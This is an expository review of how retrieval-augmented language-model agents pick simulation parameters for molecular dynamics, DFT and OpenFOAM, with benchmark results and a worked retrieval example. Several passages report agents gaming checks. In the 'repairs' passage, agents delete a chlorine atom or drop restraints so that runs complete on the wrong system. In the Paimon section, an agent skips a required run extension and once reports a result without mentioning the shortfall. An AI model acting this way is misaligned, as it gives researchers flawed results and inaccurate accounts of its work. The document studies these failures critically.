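# Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning in Language-Model Agents and the Choice of Scientific Simulation Parameters

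## What does an agent look up when it sets up a simulation?

Computer simulation lets scientists study things that are too small, too fast or too costly to watch directly. A simulation program approximately solves the equations for a physical system, such as water in a pipe or the atoms of a crystal. Researchers describe the case they want to study through settings called simulation parameters, often dozens of them, such as the temperature of a liquid or the length of a time step. Choosing these well takes training, and researchers have begun to hand part of the job to language models.

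An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a simulator, reads the results and decides the next step. If one of its tools searches documents, the agent can look up simulation settings before committing to them.

*DynaMate* (Guilbert, Masschelein and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that simulates proteins and the small molecules that bind to them. The paper includes some of the queries the agent sent to a tool that searches 90 journal articles. One query was about the right simulation temperature for trypsin, a digestive enzyme. Several were about protonation, meaning which parts of a molecule carry an extra hydrogen atom at pH 7. Others were about software, such as why a preparation program could not find a file. A good source for one of these kinds of question can be useless for another.

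### Two methods and their input files

Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates the motion of atoms. The program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by one time step, and repeats this up to millions of times. A time step is usually one or two femtoseconds (fs), and a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas and fitted constants for how atoms attract and repel one another, or from a machine-learned replacement.

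Density functional theory (DFT) computes the energy and electronic structure of a material or molecule from the identities and positions of its atoms. It works with the overall electron density and uses an approximate formula, the exchange-correlation functional, for the part of the electrons' interaction that nobody can compute exactly.

Both kinds of program read their settings from an input file, a text file in the program's own syntax. *INPUT PW*, the manual page for the main program of the common DFT package Quantum ESPRESSO, describes a file that begins with blocks of named variables for the type of calculation, the crystal and the electrons. The file then lists the elements, the atomic positions and the k-points. K-points are the sample points at which the program evaluates the electrons' wave-like states in a repeating crystal. LAMMPS, a widely used MD program, reads a script of commands.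 LAMMPS's *Input script structure* divides a typical script into four parts: units and other global choices, the box and its atoms, settings such as force-field coefficients and the time step, and the command that starts the run.

Leaving a line out of an input file is also a choice, because the code then uses its default. A LAMMPS script needs most commands only where the user wants something other than the default. In Quantum ESPRESSO, the starting magnetization of every atom type defaults to zero. A user who expects a magnetic material must change that or constrain the magnetization some other way, or the calculation will produce a nonmagnetic state.

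### Four kinds of parameter

| Kind | What it decides | Examples | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | The system and its conditions | Temperature, box size, atomic structure | The research question, an experiment, a structure database |
| Model choice | Which physics the program represents | Force field, functional, Hubbard U, turbulence model | Papers and databases that cover similar systems |
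| Numerical setting | How precisely the program computes that physics | Time step, energy cutoff, k-point mesh | A convergence test |
| Program keyword | How the input file expresses all of this | `timestep`, `ecutwfc` | The manual for the installed version |

Physical inputs mostly come from the question itself. Someone who asks how fast lithium moves in a battery fluid at room temperature has already set the temperature. The rest are often in databases. For example, the DFT agent in *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) takes atomic structures and lattice constants (the dimensions of a crystal's repeating cell) from two open collections, the Materials Project and AFLOW. Some inputs have no definitive source. Guilbert and colleagues concede that the protonation of a protein's active site is not always clear even to someone who knows the working pH, and that the choice strongly affects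 the result.

A model choice needs evidence that the model works for the type of material being simulated. For example, DFT users add the Hubbard U, an energy term measured in electronvolts, for electrons that stay close to one atom, because common functionals describe those electrons badly. The manual explains how to enter a value of U, but not whether a particular oxide needs one or how large it should be. Refining the calculation doesn't answer these questions either, because an unsuitable U gives the wrong physics however precise the calculation is. Model choices also have to be compatible with one another. In a protein simulation, the protein's force field must be compatible with the charges and formulas used for the small molecule bound to it, and Guilbert and colleagues note that even minor mismatches can make the motion unstable or unphysical. They use a typical combination of ff14SB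 for the protein, GAFF2 for the small molecule and TIP3P for water.

Unlike most simulation parameters, numerical settings can be chosen by running the simulation itself. A convergence test repeats a calculation with finer settings until the result stops changing by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, to set the energy cutoff, which limits how finely a DFT program can represent the electrons' waves, the user computes the energy of the same crystal at 40, 50, 60 and 70 rydbergs (the program's energy unit) and picks the lowest cutoff beyond which the energy barely changes. The user then does the same for the k-point mesh. Finer settings take more computer time. Doubling the mesh in each of three directions gives about eight times as many k-points, before the program exploits any symmetry, and doubling the cutoff gives nearly three times as many plane waves in that representation.

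How small a change counts as "barely" depends on the purpose. Hu and colleagues use tolerances of 20 meV per atom for coarse screening, 10 for ordinary structures and band properties, and 1 for delicate questions such as which of two crystal forms is more stable (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Their experts spent over 500 processor-hours on convergence tests for 68 materials, which helps explain why people might want to look up or guess a cutoff instead. The agent estimates how accurate a given cutoff and mesh will be and adjusts them, with help from databases and a memory of past runs. In the tests of March 2026, the best of eight models, GPT-5.2, met the 1 meV tolerance in 47.1% of cases, using about four times as much computation as the experts' settings. No other model passed 22%. A published cutoff or a model's estimate is therefore a reasonable place to start a convergence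 test, but a poor substitute for one. For the second cutoff, which applies to the electron density, Quantum ESPRESSO's developers write that "testing is mandatory" with one common type of data file for the atoms.

An agent looks up keywords in the manual because they are conventions that cannot be derived from physics. In a 2023 tutorial, the LAMMPS developers counted 110 commands, one of which, `fix`, has about 250 variants, each with its own manual page. They called reading those pages the only way to learn to write one's own scripts. In *GENIUS*, Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues (2025) turned the Quantum ESPRESSO manual page into a network of 247 linked entries for their agent to search. A request that mentions copper leads the agent to the entries on metals, even if the user never writes "metal".

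One line of an input file can involve several kinds of information. The length of the time step is a numerical setting, but its spelling and unit are matters of syntax. In a LAMMPS script, `timestep 2.0` means 2 fs with "real" units. With "metal" units, according to LAMMPS's *timestep command*, the value is in picoseconds, so the same line sets a step a thousand times longer. Units also vary within Quantum ESPRESSO. The default time step of 20 is about 0.97 fs in the main program, but another program in the package uses a unit half as large.

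### Why the model's memory is a weak source

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), who built an MD agent called Paimon, say that the leading language models' unaided knowledge of simulation is often accurate. But they found it reliable mainly for common jobs, such as a plain run at constant temperature, and prone to fail on less common ones, such as depositing metal atoms on a surface.

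This fits earlier studies cited in *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented concepts, which found that language models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Simulation software involves many rare concepts. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model specialised in programming, beat bigger models on a water-network simulator controlled through Python, but failed almost completely on Modelica, a specialised modelling language. Its training data probably contained far more Python than Modelica.

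Exact values are also hard for a model to recall because its training data mix many versions of a program, while a manual page describes one. In Quantum ESPRESSO, one of the numerical codes for crystal lattices stood for a different set of axes up to version 6.4.1 than it does in later versions. A model trained on old and new files may reproduce either convention, and both look correct.

What a model recalls also varies from run to run, so the same request can produce different procedures, which undermines any comparison between the results. Park and colleagues give this as a reason to supply written procedures even to a strong model. Guilbert and colleagues say that retrieval does not guarantee correctness, though it lets a user trace a choice back to a published source.

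### A run that finishes and a result that is right

Execution success means that a simulation runs to the end without an error. It is easy to measure, and many evaluations of simulation agents report it. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues, for example, report that their agent's input files "run to completion" in about 80% of 295 test cases. That figure does not measure how many of the files described the calculation the user wanted.

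A completed run is weak evidence that a simulation solves the right problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 220 requests for MOOSE, an engineering simulator whose input files list the terms of the equations one by one. This let the researchers write a checker that compares the equations in a file with an expert's version. Among the files that ran, 41% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash described a different problem from the one requested, most often because of a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. In a subset that the researchers solved in full, 56 of 63 faulty files gave results more than 1% away from the reference, against 6 of 48 files that passed every check. Newer models were not reliably better. Of the files that ran, 68% were wrong for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1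 Terra. The models wrote these files in one pass without any search, and the OpenAI models had extended reasoning switched off, so we can infer little from the results about a full agent.

Park and colleagues sort an agent's mistakes by their effect and by how easily someone notices them. A benign error is a small departure that leaves the physics valid. A loud error crashes the program or gives an obviously impossible result. A silent error lets the simulation finish and return plausible numbers that are wrong. Their illustration uses a single parameter. Suppose the user requested a time step of 2 fs:

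- At 1 fs the result is still valid, but the computer needs twice as many steps to cover the same stretch of time. The error is benign.
- At 3 fs the run finishes and its thermodynamics are corrupt, with nothing in the output to show it. The error is silent.
- At 10 fs the simulation crashes at once, which makes the error loud.

A textbook calculation shows why the damage grows in this way. The fastest motion in most molecules is the vibration of bonds to hydrogen, with a period of roughly 10 fs. The Verlet scheme, the usual method of stepping the atoms forward, is stable for such a vibration only if the time step is shorter than the period divided by π, here about 3.2 fs. Longer steps make the simulated bond length grow without bound. Even below the limit, the simulated bond vibrates too fast. Its frequency ω′ satisfies sin(ω′Δt/2) = ωΔt/2, where ω is the true frequency and Δt the time step,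 so it is about 2% too high at 1 fs, 8% at 2 fs and 30% at 3 fs.

A 2 fs timestep is only a good choice under certain conditions, so people who want to use it usually change something else first. Guilbert and colleagues hold the bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length. Park and colleagues start by giving hydrogen the mass of tritium, which is three times heavier, and this slows the vibrations of those bonds by a factor of about 1.6. They return to 1 fs once they restore the normal mass. An agent that copies "2 fs" from either protocol without its condition can introduce an error that gives no warning.

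Park and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes rarely fit neatly on one scale. *Reliability by Architecture* (November 2026), on simulations that couple several kinds of physics, describes setups in which every component is valid but the combination is not, such as a permitted material in the wrong region.

Repairs can also introduce errors, because an agent that reacts to a crash may remove whatever caused it. Guilbert and colleagues deliberately misspelled a chlorine atom in one input file, which stopped the preparation software. In one run the agent deleted the chlorine, a later step put hydrogen in its place, and the simulation ran to completion on a different molecule. With another protein, two of the five models got past an error by dropping the restraints that hold the protein in place while the surrounding water settles. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may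 repair files more carefully, but an agent that checks only whether the program runs without errors has no reason to prefer a correct repair.

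## How does retrieved text become part of an agent's plan?

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it processes to produce its next words. A manual on the agent's disk has no effect on a simulation until a program copies part of it into that window. The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers.

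*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. Its system joined BART, a 400-million-parameter language model, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages. For each question, a search component picked the best few passages, and the system added their text to the question. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from memory. Replacing the collection with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining. For a simulation agent, the equivalent is switching to the manual for the installed version of the software.

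### Splitting and searching

The software first splits each document into passages, since a short passage is easier to match to a question and takes up less of the context window. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles every 100 words. A cut can separate related information, such as a 2 fs time step and the condition for using it. Many systems cut at headings or let neighbouring passages overlap to make this less likely.

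Keyword search then ranks the passages by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up one term for each query word:

score = Σ IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L/L̄ is the passage's length relative to the average. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop raising the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 in *The Fusion Tax*, the defaults of a common research toolkit. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of N passages contain the word, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)).

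Suppose a manual has 1,000 passages. Five of them contain `ecutrho`, Quantum ESPRESSO's keyword for the electron-density cutoff, and 600 contain "energy". The IDF is 5.2 for `ecutrho` and 0.5 for "energy", so a match on `ecutrho` counts about ten times as much as a match on "energy". Repeating a word adds little, since ten mentions in a passage of average length score less than twice as much as one.

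Embedding search ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the query's. A neural network turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software converts the query in the same way, multiplies its list entry by entry with each passage's list, and adds up the products. Passages with the largest totals rank first. A query about "how finely to represent the charge density" can therefore find the page on `ecutrho` without containing that word.

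Keyword search and embedding search fail on different queries. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), on helping agents find software tools, gives the example of a function named `create_pull_request`. Keyword search finds it from its exact name, and embedding search finds it from "open a new GitHub PR". Chauhan and Agarwal note that embeddings can miss rare terms and identifiers, and a simulation input file consists largely of identifiers. In a search for simulation settings, embeddings can also place a paper very near the query because its subject is similar, even if it simulated a different protein at a different temperature.

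### Merging the rankings

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The scores are on unrelated scales, so a common method ignores them and uses only the positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed the formula

score = Σ 1/(k + rank)

where the sum runs over the ranked lists and k is a constant, usually 60. The page with the highest total comes first. Take three pages from a manual:

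| Page | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score with k = 60 | Score with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1/68 + 1/61 = 0.0311 | 1.125 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 | 0.667 |
| C | 1 | Not found | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 1.000 |

With k = 60, page B wins because both searches rank it fairly high. With k = 0, it comes last because a first place counts for three times as much as a third. The constant stops one search from deciding the outcome alone. Page B overtakes page A at any k above about 3.7, so the exact value matters little in this example. Cormack and colleagues also found that the exact value mattered little in their pilot test, which merged 30 versions of a search engine. Their ranking quality score was 0.207 at k = 0, 0.2145 at k = 60 and 0.210 at k = 500, while the best single version scored 0.202.

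As Page C shows, if each search returns up to 61 results, any page that appears in both lists ranks above a page that is first in one list and missing from the other. An agent that searches for an exact keyword is likely to run into this problem, since the right page may be first in the keyword search and missing from the search by meaning.

Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often merging makes search results worse, using seven collections that ranged from medical questions to scientific claims but included no software manuals. The best merging method, a weighted average of the scores, beat embedding search on average in every collection. Yet on 13% to 48% of queries, depending on the collection, it ranked the relevant documents lower than the better of the two searches had. This was most likely on queries that only one search could handle. In most cases the relevant documents were still among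 the first ten, so the lower ranking matters less to an agent that reads ten passages than to one that reads two. In September 2026 reciprocal rank fusion was nonetheless the recommended or only merging method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and the corresponding component of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents.

Some systems add a reranker, a model that reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores how well they match. This is slow, so the reranker scores only the top candidates. In the three collections where Chauhan and Agarwal's reranker improved every ranking, it fixed 71% to 90% of the queries that merging had made worse. But it made other queries worse, and the total number of worsened queries fell by a third in one collection and did not fall in the other two.

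### Into the context window

The software finally copies the surviving passages into the context window, usually next to the request and the agent's instructions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, calls such planners "context-augmented". The retrieved text may serve as background, an example of a method or a constraint, and the planner uses it to order the tasks, check that they are feasible and choose the methods.

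Whether retrieved text is background or a constraint affects which parameters an agent can choose for a simulation. A description of the water model used in a paper is background, so the agent may reasonably choose another. If the same words appeared under the heading "requirements", they would fix the choice.

The model can ignore the retrieved passages and rely on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that on the Google questions their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A plan can therefore cite a paper but use a cutoff the model learned in training.

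### One search or many

The 2020 system searched once, before answering. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that most agents now use. The model writes a thought, which is a piece of reasoning in plain language, then an action such as a search. The software carries out the action and appends the result, called the observation, to the context. The model then writes its next thought from everything written so far. Retrieved text enters the plan as an observation that later thoughts can use, and a thought may also lead to a better query.

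Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM, a Google language model, and a deliberately crude Wikipedia search that returned the first five sentences of an article. The loop judged factual claims correctly 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for reasoning without search. On questions that require combining several articles, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. But in 23% of the failures with search, the search had returned nothing useful, and the model struggled to recover. Combining the two methods worked best, for instance by falling back on the model's own knowledge when the search loop gave no answer.

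Many questions about a simulation arise only after the work has begun. A system that searches once might use the request itself as the query, such as "simulate trypsin with benzamidine bound to it", and retrieve whatever text resembles that sentence. An agent that searches in a loop can look up the temperature, then the charge of the bound molecule, and later an error message that appeared along the way.

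By 2026 many agents had stopped relying on a prepared index. Coding agents such as Claude Code can run `grep`, which prints the lines of a file that match a pattern, and then read the text around a match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared this with embedding search on BrowseComp-Plus, a test whose questions require clues from several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% correctly with embedding search and 80.0% with direct access to the files, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The gain came more from precise searches inside documents the agent had already found than from finding more of the relevant documents. A simulation agent can likewise search the installed program's manual and example files directly, with no index to keep up to date. The researchers still consider an index effective for large collections that seldom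 change, such as a library of journal articles.

How the surrounding software presents the results can matter as much as the search method. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 116 questions about long conversations. When results went straight into the context, `grep` beat embedding search in every pairing of model and agent software, though only narrowly for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (76.7% against 75.0%). The same model reached 93.1% in the researchers' own software, which also put 15 results from an embedding search in the context at the start. GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 93.1% when the `grep` results arrived in the context and 55.2% when the software wrote them to a file for the agent to open. The questions were about chat histories, so the numbers may not carry over to manuals, but the same problems could arise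 there.

Long runs also fill the context window. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe typical remedies. One of their settings cuts each search result to 20,000 characters and, once the results total 240,000 characters, erases all but those from the latest 12 turns. An agent that read about a condition while planning may therefore no longer have that text in its context when it repairs a crashed run, even though the value it chose is still in the input file.

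### A worked example: DynaMate

DynaMate, the protein-simulation agent of Guilbert and colleagues, searches at both stages. It consists of three agents, which are a planner, a worker that prepares and runs the simulation, and an analyser. Its literature tool, PaperQA, converts the question and the full text of the papers into embeddings, ranks the passages and has a language model write an answer with page references. DynaMate therefore receives another model's summary of the evidence rather than the passages. DynaMate can also search the web.

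Before the run, the agents use the tool to look for settings, including any pH or temperature at which the bound molecule works better. The worker's instructions include checking the protonation against the literature. When asked about trypsin's temperature, PaperQA answered 298.15 K, gave the paper and pages, and set aside a source that had used 300 to 320 K because it concerned a different system. Retrieval worked as intended here, because the answer takes account of the conditions and a user can check it. The planner then passes a temperature to the worker as one item in the plan, along with the length of the run, the name of the bound molecule and a list of steps.

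The retrieved temperature would have little effect on this simulation, because it differs from DynaMate's default of 300 K by less than 2 K. The literature search cannot change most of the influential settings, including the force fields, the water model, the 2 fs time step and the cutoff distance for short-range forces, because the developers fixed them in advance. In practice it can change the temperature, the protonation and a few details of preparation, and of these the protonation affects the result by far the most.

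When a step fails, the software passes the error message back to the agent, which can search again. The results here were weaker. When the preparation program could not find a file, PaperQA's answer discussed force-field templates for DNA and concluded that a file was probably missing or wrongly referenced, which was already in the error message. The 90 articles were a poor source for that question, and the developers plan to add software documentation. In the hardest case, a protein with two bound molecules, Claude 3 Opus searched the literature and Llama 3.3 searched the web for the cause of the error, but none of the five models completed the run.

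Guilbert and colleagues write that their results suggest DynaMate "benefits significantly from this retrieval layer", but their evaluation does not isolate that benefit because no run had the search switched off. The appendix adds only sample questions and answers. They tested 12 systems with three attempts per model, and counted a step as successful if the necessary files existed and were not empty. Their one comparison with laboratory measurements, for ten molecules that bind to a single protein, found a moderate correlation of 0.597. They had chosen the 90 papers to suit the proteins in the test, so a user with another protein would need a new collection.

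### Databases, procedure notes and past runs

Some agents search databases rather than journal articles, and these searches can be exhaustive. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a LAMMPS agent that chooses an interatomic potential, as materials scientists call a force field, from a repository at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The repository holds 101 potentials for copper. For each one, the agent makes a separate call to GPT-5.2 to summarise how useful it would be, based on metadata such as the abstract of the original paper. A final call compares the summaries and picks a potential.

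The task was to compute copper's energy as the crystal is compressed or stretched. The agent chose a potential from 2001 whose developers had fitted it to more data and tested it on compressed copper. An earlier agent that searched the web chose one from 1986. Reading every entry removes the risk that a search misses the best one, and it leaves a written reason for each rejection. But this is a single example, and Somasundaram and colleagues consider both potentials suitable for copper and did not compare their results.

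Other stores hold procedures. In Paimon, a system by Park and colleagues, an embedding search finds a plain-language note describing a type of simulation, including system sizes, time steps and durations. Experts can write these notes, or a language model can extract one from a paper. In a test with a solid battery material, the extracted note was not enough, and the user had to point out that the agent's crystal structure lacked the disorder among its negative ions. Paimon's LAMMPS agent also searches the official manual, and a second model marks the relevant lines.

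Giving an agent a written procedure can change its result considerably. When Somasundaram and colleagues asked their agent in one line for the melting temperature of aluminium, it returned 868 K. An established toolkit gives about 934 K, with an uncertainty of 20 K, for the same potential. The researchers then described the toolkit's method in the prompt. This method simulates solid and liquid aluminium in one box and narrows down the temperature at which neither grows. With the description, the agent's answer rose to between 947 and 950 K.

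However, the agent does not always follow even a clear rule in the notes. Under Paimon's note for lithium in battery fluids, the agent should extend a run by one nanosecond if a measure of fit quality falls below 0.97. In 30 complete simulations, several runs fell slightly below that. Three times the agent extended the run and reported a converged value. Four times it did not extend the run, and one of those reports did not mention the problem. The agent cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, so it seems to have weighed the rule against the user's wording.

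Agents can also retrieve records of their own past runs. Paimon saves a summary and the main scripts of each completed run, and attaches the record of a similar earlier task when it starts a new one. Park and colleagues tested this with 300 runs per configuration, using records from a different battery fluid than the one under study. The records raised the success rate by about six percentage points, to 74.7%, with small gains at every stage. These records came from successful runs. A system that saved every finished run would also save silent errors and reuse them as examples in later tasks. The DFT agent of Hu and colleagues also keeps records of past runs, whereas DynaMate does not.

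### Putting the whole manual in the context

If the documentation is short enough, the agent can keep all of it in the context instead of searching it. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* for Renormalizer, a Python package for simulating quantum systems with many interacting parts. They put about 43,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of selected documentation in the agent's instructions. About half was tutorials, and the rest was example scripts and extracts from the source code, which would take about 0.8 million tokens in full.

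They give three reasons. These methods are rare in training data, so the model invents details when it works from memory. An agent that does not know the package may not know what to search for. Searches of raw source code often return fragments without context, which confuse the agent. The agents could still open the source files to debug.

The study compared three set-ups on three physics problems, with five runs of each problem and scores from 0 to 10. The baseline agent had no documentation and had to search the source code. The second set-up had the documentation in its context. The third divided the work among a coordinator and seven specialised agents, and gave the documentation to the one that wrote the code. The researchers report that the documentation improved the results substantially and that dividing the work improved them further. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score rose from 0.87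 with the baseline to 8.13 with the third set-up. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 9.47 with the third set-up, and 87% of its runs were perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost most of its points to malformed tool calls, a fault unrelated to the physics. All three models date from 2025.

In one case, a baseline agent did not increase the bond dimension, a numerical setting that limits how much correlation between parts of the simulated system the calculation can represent. The program therefore simulated the system's evolution with a bond dimension of 1, and nearly every point of the resulting diagram was unusable. The full agent system tested values of 8, 12 and 16 on the same problem before its main runs.

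These results support giving an agent good documentation, but they are little evidence on whether it should search that documentation or keep all of it in context. The baseline agent searched the source code, which is worse material, and no set-up searched the same 43,000 tokens of tutorials and examples. Choosing those tutorials and examples also took expertise, since several of the researchers develop Renormalizer and knew what a newcomer needs.

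Cost limits this approach because an agent's software sends the whole context to the model again at every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 100 to 150 tool calls per task at about $1.25 per million input tokens. At that price, 43,000 tokens cost about five cents per call, while the full source code would cost about a dollar per call, or more than $100 per task before any discount for repeated text. A package with a compact set of tutorials can fit comfortably in the context. LAMMPS has hundreds of command pages, so it is better suited to search, or to a short guide in the context that directs the agent to the relevant pages.

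## Does retrieving manuals and example cases help an agent write inputs that run?

Researchers have studied this question most closely with OpenFOAM, a free program for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing liquids and gases. An OpenFOAM simulation is a folder of text files called a case. Files in `system` set the time step, run length and numerical methods, files in `constant` describe the fluid and the turbulence model, and files in `0` give the starting values and boundary conditions. A case typically has six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total. The files depend on one another, so changing the turbulence model in one file may require a new starting value in another.

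OpenFOAM comes with a library of tutorials, which are complete cases that run as supplied. Most OpenFOAM agents search these first. They usually retrieve a working file and then change it to suit the request.

### The first OpenFOAM agents

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOpenFOAM*, divided the work among four agents. The architect finds a similar tutorial and lists the files the new case needs. The input writer writes those files, and the runner starts the simulation. If the simulation crashes, the reviewer reads the error messages and tells the input writer what to change, for up to 20 rounds. They tested the system with GPT-4o on eight tasks, ten times each. In 85% of the attempts, the simulation finished and a person judged that it met every requirement in the request. Four tasks succeeded every time, while a heated cavity succeeded in 40% of attempts.

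*OpenFOAMGPT* (Pandey, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with and without retrieval. Without it, the agent could set up one of six cases with GPT-4o and two with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Most failures were in the file that describes the geometry and the mesh, the grid of small cells on which the program solves the equations. When the researchers supplied a detailed version of that file, the agent with o1-preview set up five of the six cases without retrieval. With retrieval, it set up all six with either model.

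However, the six test cases were tutorials, so the collection contained the answers. One generated file differed from the retrieved one, which Pandey and colleagues attributed to a limit on the length of the model's output. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can find the right case and copy it. That is useful for problems that resemble a tutorial, but it gives little evidence about other problems. MetaOpenFOAM's eight tasks were also tutorials, with some parameters changed.

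MetaOpenFOAM's pass rate was much lower in a larger test. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 110 tasks covering a wider range of physics. Only 17.3% of the cases ran with GPT-4o, the model from the original test, and 55.5% ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenFOAMGPT's code was not public, so Yue and colleagues substituted their own agent with its reviewer removed. The substitute reached 45.5% with GPT-4o and 37.3% with Claude. These results probably underrate OpenFOAMGPT, which, unlike the substitute, returns error logs to the model and tries again.

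### Foam-Agent's layered index

Foam-Agent, the system that Yue and colleagues built, also searches the tutorials, but it splits them into several indexes. In a later paper on the system, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) describe four:

| Index | What it holds | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The folders and files of each tutorial | Listing the files the new case needs |
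| Details | Settings for boundaries, numerical methods and physical models | Writing each file |
| Scripts | The commands that run each tutorial, in order | Writing the run script |
| Commands | Documentation of OpenFOAM's utilities | Choosing the options of a command |

The agent first classifies the request, for example by the kind of physics and the solver (the OpenFOAM program for a particular type of flow). It then searches the structure index for a similar case and plans the files. For each later stage, it searches the matching index by embedding, takes the ten closest passages, and discards any that are too dissimilar or fail a check on the solver. Separate indexes keep run scripts, boundary conditions and folder listings out of a single ranking, where a passage of the wrong type could displace the right one.

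Foam-Agent also writes the files in a fixed order, with `system` first, then `constant`, then `0`. It gives the language model the earlier files that each new file depends on. If a turbulence model has already been chosen, for example, the language model can use that choice to determine which starting values are needed.

Yue and colleagues tested these features with ablations, which remove one component to measure its effect. Without the reviewer, 57.3% of the 110 cases ran with the layered index and 44.6% with a single one, a difference of 14 cases. With the reviewer, the rates were 88.2% and 84.6%, a difference of four cases, which could be chance. The fixed writing order also helped more without the reviewer, adding 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with about two with it.

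The reviewer made the largest difference, raising the success rate from about 50% to over 80% in every configuration. After a crash, software extracts the errors from the log, and the reviewer receives them with the affected files and a history of earlier fixes, so that it does not repeat them. It can make up to ten attempts but needed fewer than two on average. Evidently, OpenFOAM's error messages would have exposed most of the mistakes that better retrieval prevented.

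Both settings of the index experiment used retrieval, so the experiment measures the benefit of a better search but not what the agent would lose without any search.

### Comparing the result with a reference

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) supplied that missing comparison and also checked the physics. Its team overlaps with Foam-Agent's. Its OpenFOAM test, FoamBench, has 110 basic cases, which are variations on 11 tutorials, and 16 advanced cases that experts wrote. The requests usually name the solver, the boundary conditions and the time step, so the basic cases mainly test whether an agent can turn given choices into valid files. In the advanced cases, the agent must also work out the mesh and sometimes choose a turbulence model.

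The researchers compare the final flow field with a reference simulation:

error = 100% × Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Here y is the reference value at a point and ŷ is the agent's value. A case succeeds if it runs and the error is at most 10%. This limit is generous because the formula squares the differences, so an error of 10% corresponds to a typical deviation of about 32% of the field's typical size. But it can be too strict for unsteady flows, where a sound simulation may fail because its vortices arrive slightly early or late.

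The best system was Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It got 83.6% of the basic cases to run, but only 33.6% succeeded. Of the 16 advanced cases, ten ran and four succeeded. On the basic cases, the ablation gave these results:

| Set-up | Ran | Ran and matched the reference | Share of finished runs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no retrieval or reviewer | 6.4% | 4.5% | About 70% |
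| Retrieval only | 37.3% | 20.0% | 54% |
| Reviewer only | 47.3% | 24.5% | 52% |
| Both | 83.6% | 33.6% | 40% |

Retrieval adds 31 percentage points to the execution rate when it is added first and 36 when it is added after the reviewer. The reviewer adds 41 points when it is added first and 46 when it is added after retrieval. Averaged over the two orders, retrieval accounts for about 44% of the gain in execution and the reviewer for 56%. For success against the reference, the shares are similar, at 42% and 58%. The first row is a plain prompt without the agent's planning steps, so some of the gain credited to retrieval and the reviewer may come from the planning.

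The last column falls as more cases run. Adding the reviewer to retrieval got 51 more cases to finish, but only 15 more to match the reference. Error messages cover only problems that stop the program, and Foam-Agent makes no more repairs once a run finishes, so a wrong coefficient or boundary value that doesn't cause an error stays in the file.

In the same test, retrieving tutorials did not measurably improve MetaOpenFOAM's success rate. It succeeded on 13.6% of the basic cases with both retrieval and the reviewer, 14.5% without retrieval, and 0.9% without the reviewer. Retrieval did make its files more similar to the experts' files, raising the text-overlap score from 0.52 to 0.76, but a file can closely resemble the reference and still differ in the few numbers that determine the result.

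The advanced cases are too few for firm conclusions, but Foam-Agent's successes on them fell from four to two when the researchers removed either component. One failure shows that a store of tutorials cannot always supply the right geometry. The request described a flow past two square obstacles and gave their positions and sizes, but the agent built the wrong geometry.

### A network of keywords for Quantum ESPRESSO

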